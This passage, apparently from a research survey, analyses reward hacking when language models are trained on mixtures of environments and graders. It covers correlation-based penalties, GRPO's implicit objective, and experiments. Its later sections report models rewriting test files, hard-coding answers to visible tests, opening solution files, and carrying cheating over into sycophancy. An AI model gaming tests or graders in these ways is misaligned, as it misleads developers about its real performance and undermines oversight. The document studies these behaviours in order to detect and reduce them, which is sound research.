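With a visible context, a bound of d on the mixture implies only a bound of d/p_c in environment c, which is 147 times weaker if there are 147 equally likely environments. With a hidden context, it implies no bound for any single environment, because of the cancellation.

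The main objection is that uniform bounds are hard to get, because they have to cover the worst policy, including one that finds an exploit nobody has thought of. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Averaging over graders reduces such an error but can still leave it large. If 146 graders are perfect and one has a d_c of 50, the mixture's d is 0.34, which is a lot when returns run from 0 to 1.

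### Bounds on the size of inversions

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes the strict definition differently. In its graded version, which we can restate for rewards, an inversion counts only if both gaps exceed a tolerance ε:

J(π) − J(π′) > ε and J̃(π′) − J̃(π) > ε.

A uniform error bound rules out large inversions. Adding the two inequalities shows that the error moves by more than 2ε between the two policies, which is impossible if ε is at least d. The paper uses this step to find how far ahead a system can safely plan with slightly wrong transition probabilities. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the true and modeled probabilities (half the sum of their absolute differences), and let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, the two returns of any memoryless policy differ by at most

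B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

For δ = 0.01, B is 0.83 at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. At the same δ, a designer who tolerates inversions of size 1 can plan over an effective horizon of 11 steps. If each environment in a mixture is an imperfect simulator, the values of B average just as the d_c do, but the safe horizons don't.

The converse fails, because small inversions don't imply a small error. The two identical houses with the proxy [1, 1, 0] show that bounds on the size of inversions don't combine. Over deterministic policies, ε is 0 in each house. In the pair, giving up both kitchens for one attic is an inversion in which both gaps are 0.5, the largest that the uniform bound allows. If we multiply all the rewards by 100, ε is still 0 in each house but the gaps in the pair grow to 50, so no formula can give the size of the pair's gaps from the two values of ε alone.

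### Correlation with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues don't ask for a guarantee over all policies. They start from a base policy π₀, which represents the behavior the designer had in mind when writing or learning the reward. To define correlation, they multiply the visit counts by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1, which turns them into a probability distribution μ over pairs of a state and an action. Returns are then average rewards under μ. A proxy R̃ is r-correlated with the true reward R if

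r = average of [(R̃ − J̃(π₀))/σ̃] × [(R − J(π₀))/σ]

is positive, where the average runs over the pairs the base policy visits, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the same pairs. They call such a proxy hackable if a policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the base policy. This is a different test from the one Skalse and colleagues use, because it compares policies only with the base policy.

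One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help regulate the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A policy trained to maximize it blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Their Theorem 5.1 limits the damage. It applies to any policy π that never visits a pair the base policy doesn't visit:

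(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (J̃(π) − J̃(π₀))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It is zero when they are the same and grows quickly when the policy often visits pairs that the base policy rarely visits.

To prove the theorem, let Z̃ and Z be the proxy and true rewards, standardized to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy π₀. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, Z̃ − rZ, has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Moving from π₀ to π changes its average by the sum of (μ_π − μ₀)(Z̃ − rZ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from rZ, and dividing by r gives the theorem.

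Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy return by half a standard deviation. If χ² is 0.3, the true return rises by at least 0.21 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the theorem allows the true return to fall by up to 0.125 standard deviations.

This suggests maximizing the proxy return minus σ̃√(1 − r²) times √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm for this ORPO, and they tested such penalties in five settings. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the base policy had a true return of −72,600, and training on the proxy alone lowered it to −599,000. Training with the penalty on visit counts gave −47,600, while the penalty that language-model developers commonly use, which compares action probabilities, gave −73,400. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

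The theorem doesn't guarantee improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both returns but the theorem's right-hand side is never positive. In such a problem, the method may do no better than the base policy.

### Why a pooled correlation can mislead

Theorem 5.1 carries over to a mixture if we include the environment label in each pair. The policy doesn't have to see the label, because the proof uses only the visit distributions. Because no policy can change which environment comes up, μ_π and μ₀ both carry the same factor p(c) in environment c. One such factor cancels in the ratio, which leaves

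χ² = p₁χ²₁ + p₂χ²₂ + … + pₙχ²ₙ.

The divergence of the mixture is therefore the weighted average of the environments' divergences. With 147 equally weighted environments, a policy could have zero divergence in 146 of them and a divergence of 147 in the last, and the average would be only 1.

The correlation doesn't average this way. Suppose an easy and a hard environment are equally likely, and both rewards have variance 1 within each. Under the base policy, both rewards average 2 in the easy environment and −2 in the hard one. Within each environment, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is −0.5, so behavior with a higher proxy reward tends to have a lower true reward. The pooled covariance is −0.5 from within the environments plus 4 from the difference between their means, or 3.5. Each reward has a pooled variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the pooled correlation is 3.5/5 = +0.7.

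The reverse can happen too. If the means are (2, −2) and (−2, 2) and the correlation within each environment is +0.5, the pooled correlation is (0.5 − 4)/5 = −0.7. This proxy would fail the definition, although it is a useful guide in both environments.

The theorem is still true in the first example, but it no longer helps. Suppose a change of policy shifts visits towards high-proxy actions in both environments, with √χ² equal to a small number t. The proxy return rises by t and the true return falls by 0.5t. With pooled figures throughout, the theorem allows a fall of up to 0.85t, so its bound holds. The penalty is √5 × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 1.6 for each unit of √χ², while the proxy can gain at most 1, so ORPO would correctly stay at the base policy. But a developer who mixes the figures, measuring r on pooled scores and taking the standard deviation of 1 from within an environment, would set the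 penalty at 0.71, accept the change and lose 0.5t of true return.

We can fix the measure by subtracting each environment's mean reward under the base policy, separately for the proxy and the true reward. This shifts every policy's return in an environment by the same amount, so comparisons between policies stay the same, and it removes the variation that no policy can influence. The correlation becomes −0.5 in the first example and +0.5 in the second, where the theorem now guarantees a true gain of at least 0.27t. We can do the same for anything else decided by chance before the policy acts, such as which prompt the model gets.

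Even a centered correlation can be high when the rewards are negatively correlated in one environment. If the rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and standard deviations of 3 in one environment, and a correlation of −0.5 and standard deviations of 1 in another, the centered correlation is (8.1 − 0.5)/(9 + 1) = 0.76.

We could instead apply Theorem 5.1 to each environment with its own r_c and average the results. If every environment's bound is positive, the true return of the mixture rises regardless of the stakes. If some are negative, the average depends on the spread of the true reward in each environment, σ_c, which is again an unknown scale.

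### Training against the worst correlated reward

ORPO's objective rests on a lower bound that isn't the best possible one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* works out the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. If e is the policy's average standardized proxy reward, its true return improves on the base policy's by at least

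r e − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − e²)

standard deviations. In the example with r = 0.8, e = 0.5 and χ² = 0.3, this guarantees 0.27 instead of 0.21. The method, called Max-Min, trains the policy to maximize this quantity. Where the base policy never goes, the correlation says nothing about the true reward and the worst case is unlimited.

The experiments use the same five settings, with five random seeds each. The table gives true returns in their original units and worst-case returns in standard deviations. Higher is better throughout.

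| Setting | True return: base policy | True return: ORPO | True return: Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| insulin | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

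Max-Min had better worst-case results than ORPO in every setting, as expected of a method trained on that measure. Its true reward was lower than ORPO's in three settings and higher in two. In the pandemic simulation, ORPO scored below the base policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features scored best there, at −9.9.

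Max-Min's performance depends heavily on the choice of r. In the traffic simulation, training with r = 0.3 or 0.4 easily beat the base policy, but r = 0.5 scored −1,034 and r = 0.1 scored −1,428, both worse than doing nothing. Developers can estimate r if they can label some of the base policy's behavior with the true reward. With 100 independent labels and an estimate of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. For a mixture, developers must first center the labels by environment. Neither paper tests a mixture of different environments, so it is unknown how well these penalties work there.

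### Certifying a sample

A developer who generates environments automatically may have too many to check. Suppose they draw 300 at random and all of them pass a test. If a share f of all environments would fail, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once f exceeds 0.00994. So with 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of environments would fail. Showing at the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% would fail takes about 3,000 passes in a row.

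This works for any test, but the value of the result depends on the test. If the test is a strict certificate, 300 passes give no information about trade-offs between environments. If it is a uniform error bound on a common scale, we can combine the two results. Suppose both returns always lie between 0 and 1, and an environment passes if its d_c is at most 0.1. An environment that fails has a d_c of at most 1, so the mixture's d is at most 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.11, and a policy change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by at most about 0.22. This holds for every policy at once, including one trained after the check.

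That calculation needs an upper limit on the damage, which the sample can't provide. If a failing environment could do 1,000 units of damage instead of 1, a 1% failure rate could mean average damage of 10, and 300 passes would look the same in both cases.

The sample also has to be random. A developer who repairs the failures and then counts 300 passes has learned only about those 300 environments. To learn about the rest, the developer has to repair the generator and draw a new sample. If the trainer later changes the training weights and makes some environments up to ten times as likely, the failing share could rise from 1% to 10%. The result also doesn't cover environments that the generator would never produce, no matter how many sampled environments pass.

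### Bounds on returns in new environments

Research on meta-reinforcement learning asks a related question about returns: how well does a policy trained on n sampled environments do on new ones? Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, estimate the distribution of environments from the sample by replacing each sampled environment with a small cloud of similar ones. They then find the best policy for the estimated distribution. If each of T steps costs at most C, its expected cost exceeds the lowest achievable by at most

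2CT × ‖f − f̂‖₁,

where f is the true density of environments, f̂ is the estimate, and ‖f − f̂‖₁ is the total absolute difference between them. The argument is the one behind the 2d bound, with the estimated mixture in the role of the proxy.

The bound on the shortfall shrinks with n in proportion to (log n / n)^(α/(2α + k)), where k is the number of parameters that describe an environment and α, at most 1, measures how smooth the density is. With α = 1, halving the bound takes somewhat more than eight times as many environments if there is one parameter, and more than 4,000 times as many if there are ten. Rimon and colleagues show that a smaller k is enough if the environments vary in only a few directions, such as the position of a goal along a curve. A collection that ranges from spreadsheets to compilers is unlikely to vary in so few.

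These results assume that training uses the true reward. If it uses a proxy, we can add the two errors. A policy whose proxy return on the full distribution is within ρ of the best proxy return has a true return within ρ + 2d of the best true return.

Such a bound limits the average shortfall but not the share of environments in which the trained policy goes wrong. The shortfall is measured against the policy that is best for the whole distribution, and a trained policy can beat that policy in some environments and do much worse in others while the average shortfall stays small.

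Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, allows the new environments to come from a different distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected drop in return from the training environments to the new ones is at most the sum of three terms. One term depends on how much information the shared parameters contain about the particular training sample, and it shrinks as n grows if that information grows more slowly than n. Another depends on how much information each adapted policy contains about its own environment. This term is an average over environments, so adding more of them doesn't by itself reduce it.

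The remaining term is √(2D)/(1 − γ), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Training on more environments does not reduce it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a divergence of only 0.01 allows a drop of 1.4 out of a maximum return of 10. Liu splits D into differences in starting states, transition probabilities and rewards, so a developer can see which kind of mismatch matters most. D can be infinite, for example when training includes environments that never occur in use. Liu derives a separate bound for that case, which can get worse as a developer adds training environments unrelated to the ones that matter.

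## What this implies for training language models

Training a language model on many tasks resembles a mixture with a visible context, because the prompt usually shows the kind of task. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a joint run in which each environment's samples go to their own verifier or reward model. But the model rarely sees the whole grader. In a coding task, for example, it may see a few of the tests, but the others are usually hidden.

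We can therefore treat each prompt as a visible context and average over the graders that might come with it. Suppose 10% of coding tasks have no hidden tests, so a program that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests gets full marks on those tasks and nothing on the rest. If the model can't recognize these tasks, hard-coding has an average proxy return of 0.1, and honest work does better wherever the model succeeds more than 10% of the time. Once it can recognize them, hard-coding earns 1 on exactly those tasks, and a certificate that relied on the model's ignorance no longer holds. (This is a derivation.)

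The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the policy set contains only the behaviors that some setting of the weights can produce. The earlier argument about neural networks covers such sets if the return is an analytic function of the weights. The return isn't analytic for every current model. The Nemotron models, for example, are mixture-of-experts networks, in which a router passes each token to a few of many sub-networks. A tiny change in the weights can switch the router to a different sub-network and make the return jump, so the argument doesn't directly apply.

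### Where the fit is poor

The fixed probabilities of a mixture are an idealization, as the Avalon-M1 run showed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a curriculum that moves from tasks the model usually solves to tasks it usually fails. When progress stalls, the developers measure the model's success rates again and build a new curriculum.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on code repair, terminal work and office automation, then added the development of new software features partway through. For coding and terminal tasks, 60% of the sampling budget goes to tasks that the model has solved at least once. Within that share, a task's weight depends on its latest success rate p:

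w(p) = exp(−(p − 0.25)² / (2 × 0.25²)).

A task has a weight of 1 if the model solves it a quarter of the time, and about 0.01 if the model always solves it. The training weights therefore depend on the policy, so every improvement changes the objective.

The same run shows that a model can get worse, by some measures, at a kind of task that is not yet in the mixture. In the first stage, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 43.6 to 54.2. On the feature development benchmark, the share of tests passed fell from 37.9% to 28.6%, although the share of features fully completed rose from 3% to 6%. After feature development joined the training, the share of tests passed recovered to 39.9%. Training on more environments seems to limit such damage. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable gains from training on 21 environments at once, but severe regressions on other benchmarks after training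 on only one.

The update rule can also differ from gradient ascent on the mixture return. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same prompt. GRPO usually clips its updates, so once an answer's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favored direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective in that update.

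Many trainers also subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, and this can change the optimum itself. Mroueh derives a formula for the success rate that results from repeatedly solving the penalized problem exactly, without clipping. With a strong penalty (β = 1), a prompt with an initial success rate of 0.5 ends up close to 1, but a prompt that starts at 0.1 stops at about 0.45. With β = 0.1, both end up close to 1. (The numbers are derivations from Mroueh's formula.)

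### What GRPO maximizes

For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the success rate is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.5, a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1. At p = 0.9, a success counts as +1/3 and a failure as −3.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out how this division changes the objective. Without it, the average update for a prompt follows the gradient of p, so training raises the average success rate. With it, the update follows

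∇p / √(p(1 − p)),

which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. With large groups and no clipping or penalty, GRPO therefore in effect maximizes the average of arcsin √p over the prompts. Multiplying by 2/π puts this on a scale from 0 to 1.

Since arcsin √p increases with p, GRPO's objective ranks policies correctly on any single prompt. It can still rank them wrongly on a mixture. Suppose two prompts are equally common, their graders are perfect, and the true return is the average success rate. The table compares four pairs of success rates. (The values are derivations.)

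| Objective | 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.38 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average success rate | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GRPO: average of (2/π) arcsin √p | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| rejection sampling: average of log p | −0.40 | −0.48 | −1.20 | −1.13 |

Changing the success rates in two environments from (0.9, 0.5) to (1.0, 0.38) lowers their average but raises GRPO's objective. This is an inversion, even though neither grader makes a mistake. Rejection sampling, which trains only on correct answers, comes close to maximizing the average of log p, where p is the success rate in each environment. The average of log p correctly falls in this example, but it can make the opposite kind of error. It rises when the success rates go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.15), although the average success rate falls.

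In terms of the common-scale condition, each prompt has a scale of 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is its success rate. The scale is 2 at a success rate of 0.5 and about 10 at 0.99, so a gain of one point on a prompt at 0.99 can outweigh a loss of almost five points on a prompt at 0.5. No fixed set of sampling weights can correct this, because the scales change with the policy.

This objective isn't linear in visit counts, so Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. But the argument for analytic networks does, provided that every success rate stays strictly between 0 and 1. Over all settings of the weights, GRPO's objective is therefore hackable unless it ranks every setting exactly as the average success rate does. (This is a derivation.)

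The effect is weaker with the small groups that trainers use. Davis and Recht also give a formula for groups of any size. With eight attempts per prompt, going from (0.9, 0.5) to (1.0, 0.38) raises the objective only from 0.691 to 0.697. If all eight attempts succeed, there is no update, which removes most of the extra weight on nearly solved prompts. The largest possible ratio between a prompt's scale and the scale at p = 0.5 is about 1.4 with eight attempts and 2.0 with 16, the group size in Nemotron 3.5. (These figures are derivations too.)

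Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these rescalings to the plain success rate. They also call the choice "superfluous" if the policy is expressive enough and training finds the global maximum. In that case, the best policy under any increasing function of the success rate answers every prompt correctly, so the choice of function affects only the path training takes to that policy.

With limited capacity, the choice can matter at the optimum too. Suppose the success rates on two prompts can add up to at most 1.4. Every policy that uses this whole budget has an average success rate of 0.70, but GRPO's objective is 0.63 at (0.7, 0.7) and 0.72 at (1.0, 0.4). Even if an equal split allowed a slightly higher total, GRPO's objective would still favor the unequal one. (This is a derivation.)

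*GoLongRL* (2026) points out that dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation both corrects for scale and adds weight for difficulty. It instead computes one standard deviation per task, so all prompts in a task have the same scale at a given step, and adjusts for difficulty separately. This removes the distortion within a task and makes the extra weight for hard prompts a deliberate choice.

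### Combining rewards within one task

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) ran perhaps the closest experiment to training on a mixture with mismatched rewards, although they combined rewards within one task instead of combining environments. The model gets a main reward for correct answers and an extra reward for something else, such as brevity, and training uses a single number computed from both.

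Multi-reward hacking occurs when every policy that maximizes the combined reward has a strictly lower true return than some policy that does not maximize it. This is a stronger condition than hackability because even perfect optimization of the combined reward then leads to a policy that is worse than some alternative.

A model that gets both rewards for every answer is in the same position as one that faces two equally likely environments, one paying for correctness and the other for brevity, and can't tell them apart. If it could, it would write a full solution in the first and a short reply in the second. The results therefore say more about mixtures with a hidden context than about those with a visible one. (This comparison is a derivation.)

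Their Theorem 1 concerns a model with three options. Aiming for brevity always earns the brevity reward and gives a correct answer with probability η. Aiming for correctness earns the brevity reward with probability η and gives a correct answer with probability η + (1 − η)ρ. The third option earns nothing. The theorem covers every rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike, as long as earning one counts for more than earning none and earning both counts for at least as much as earning one. If η and ρ are both below 1, training with an idealized version of GRPO that follows the average update makes the model converge to always aiming for brevity, whatever it did at first.

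If we add the rewards with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, aiming for brevity earns 1.10 on average and aiming for correctness earns 1.01. The brevity reward is slightly easier to get, so training settles on brevity, even though only 10% of the answers are then correct, compared with 91% when aiming for correctness.

The experiments used Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming tasks. The proposed remedy, trust-anchored gating, gives the extra reward only when the main one is satisfied. A short correct answer scores 1, a long correct one scores 0.5, and a wrong one scores 0. To choose the main reward, the method trains the model briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the model least.

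The table shows results for Qwen3-4B as pass@4, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Extra reward | Correctness reward only | Sum of rewards | Trust-anchored gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer shorter than 200 tokens | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| negative final answer | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |
| program runs in under 60 ms | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
| program exits in under 3 ms | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.585 |

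When the reward was the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, answers shrank to an average of nine tokens, so the model was only guessing. Gating reduced the average length from 310 tokens to 175 and lowered pass@4 by about five percentage points.

Giving the extra reward a smaller weight didn't reliably help. With a weight of 0.1 for negative answers and 0.9 for correctness, pass@4 was 0.616 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.040 for Qwen3-1.7B. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. On the hardest prompts, where no attempt in a group is correct, the only rewards are 0 and 0.1, and the division produces the same updates as rewards of 0 and 1.

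The extra rewards are artificial, and gating requires one reward that clearly comes first. Gating also wouldn't help with a mixture of coding tasks and slide decks, because an episode that asks for slides contains no code to condition the slide reward on.

### Which hacks training finds

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle to study when models learn during training to use the hacks that a proxy reward allows. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the puzzle file and the file that tests its answer. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, while the true reward depends on whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

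Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning, although all eight had the same environment and the same two rewards. The result changed when Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. After this fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its answers. When they removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed close to zero after reinforcement learning.

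The kind of cheating also varied. After fine-tuning on the unfiltered data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test so it would pass. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which did not have this fine-tuning, changed the target to a number it could reach. Both behaviors have a high proxy return and no true return, so hackability theory can't predict which one a model will learn.

Training settings also affect reward hacking. *SimHack* (2026) finds that the onset of hacking shifts with model size, the number of attempts per prompt, learning rate and prompt order. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three algorithms under exploitable rewards and finds that their relative robustness depends on model size. The definition of hackability includes none of these factors.

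A model's behavior in one environment does not reliably predict its behavior in another. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text-based games and recorded which models used them. GPT-5.4 never opened a file containing the solution, but it exploited bugs in the games' code in 28% of its runs. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the solution file in 56% of its runs and exploited the bugs in 32%. Most models cheated more as the games became harder. This is roughly what we would expect, since cheating increases the return more when honest play rarely wins.

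Repairing a grader may also not undo what the model has learned. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes experiments on a model that was already hacking. Blocking two of three kinds of exploit concentrated the hacking on the third. Training on the true reward suppressed the hacking, but a measure of the model's underlying ability to exploit a proxy stayed high. In the mixture model, however, a repaired environment is equivalent to one that never had a flaw, because only the current rewards matter.

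### How shared weights spread or suppress a hack

The mixture model can explain some of the ways a hack spreads. Suppose a hack earns 1 where the grader accepts it and 0 elsewhere, and the language model has to use it at the same rate on every prompt. If graders accept it on a share u of the prompts, its average proxy return is u. Using it more often raises the training score only if u is higher than the language model's current average score.

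For a model with an average score of 0.4, a hack that works on 10% of prompts isn't worth learning. The sound graders then protect the model from the flawed ones. If the hack works on 60% of prompts, the flawed graders also spoil the model's behavior where the grading is sound. (This is a derivation.)

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) derive a more general version of this threshold in *Wrong the Same Way*. It weights each prompt by how likely the model is to answer it wrongly and by how strongly an update on that prompt affects the others. This version describes only part of the effect of training, so they also ran experiments.

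They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Every condition had the same number of grading errors, but the number of problems with the same accepted wrong answer varied.

Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this fell to 2.5%, because all the other problems penalized that answer. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the average was 16%, but it ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, so the increase from 13% could be noise. At three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose in every run, by about 60 percentage points on average. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer affected the result,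 which confirms that the shared weights caused the effect.

The same study compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of grading errors. One removed a wrong answer that the grader accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that were each specific to one problem. True accuracy was higher after repairing the shared error than after the other repair, by 8 percentage points at the standard learning rate and 38 at the higher one. The proxy return ended at 0.973 or above under both repairs, so developers would not have seen this difference in the training score. They would also have rated the two repairs equally if they had audited each environment separately and counted its flaws. Developers should therefore check whether several graders share a flaw, especially if the model already tends to make that mistake.

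### Behavior outside the training mixture

In the multiplication study, "the same hack" means the same two digits. For a language model, the rewards don't determine whether rewriting a test file and hard-coding a program's output count as the same behavior.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether cheating on their puzzle carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems not used in the reinforcement learning. The models saw at most three of each problem's tests. Another language model judged whether each program that passed the visible tests was a cheat, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

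| Model | Cheating before any training | Cheating after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

Part of this increase came from the fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B, however, the rate was only 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. Models had learned to cheat on the puzzle by overriding the test, but on HumanEval they instead hard-coded answers to the visible tests.

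The mixture model can't predict this result, because HumanEval had a training weight of zero. Two policies that behave identically on the puzzle have the same training return, even if only one of them cheats on HumanEval. Only a theory of how neural networks generalize could explain why training produces one rather than the other.

A certificate for the new environment wouldn't prevent the spread either. If the grader there is sound, cheating lowers the proxy return and the true return together, so there is no inversion. When the environment is part of the training run, the logging check described earlier can reveal the fall in proxy return. Otherwise, a developer finds out only by testing the model there. (This is a derivation.)

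Hacks can also spread between less similar tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming on coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Released models provide similar but less controlled evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. On eight test settings, exploitation rose by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model, with a much larger increase on coding tasks than on others. The later models were also more capable, and some of the earlier ones struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to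 cheat at all.

Adding soundly graded tasks doesn't necessarily stop reward hacking from spreading. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on coding environments with exploitable graders. They then gave it new coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%.

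They also trained versions of the model that had first learned a written set of principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations. These versions still learned to cheat on the coding problems. In some runs, about a quarter of the training consisted of questions whose answers a judge graded for following the principles, but this didn't reduce the cheating. After the same coding training, however, these versions cheated about half as often as the original model on single-turn text tasks unlike the coding environments.

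Khursheed and colleagues note that a larger share of such questions, or multi-step tasks with tools, might have worked better. In the multiplication study, sound grading suppressed a hack because other problems penalized exactly the same answer. Here, some of the added questions were about not gaming a metric, but they were single-turn conversations, and learning to answer them well apparently didn't teach the model not to exploit a flawed test.
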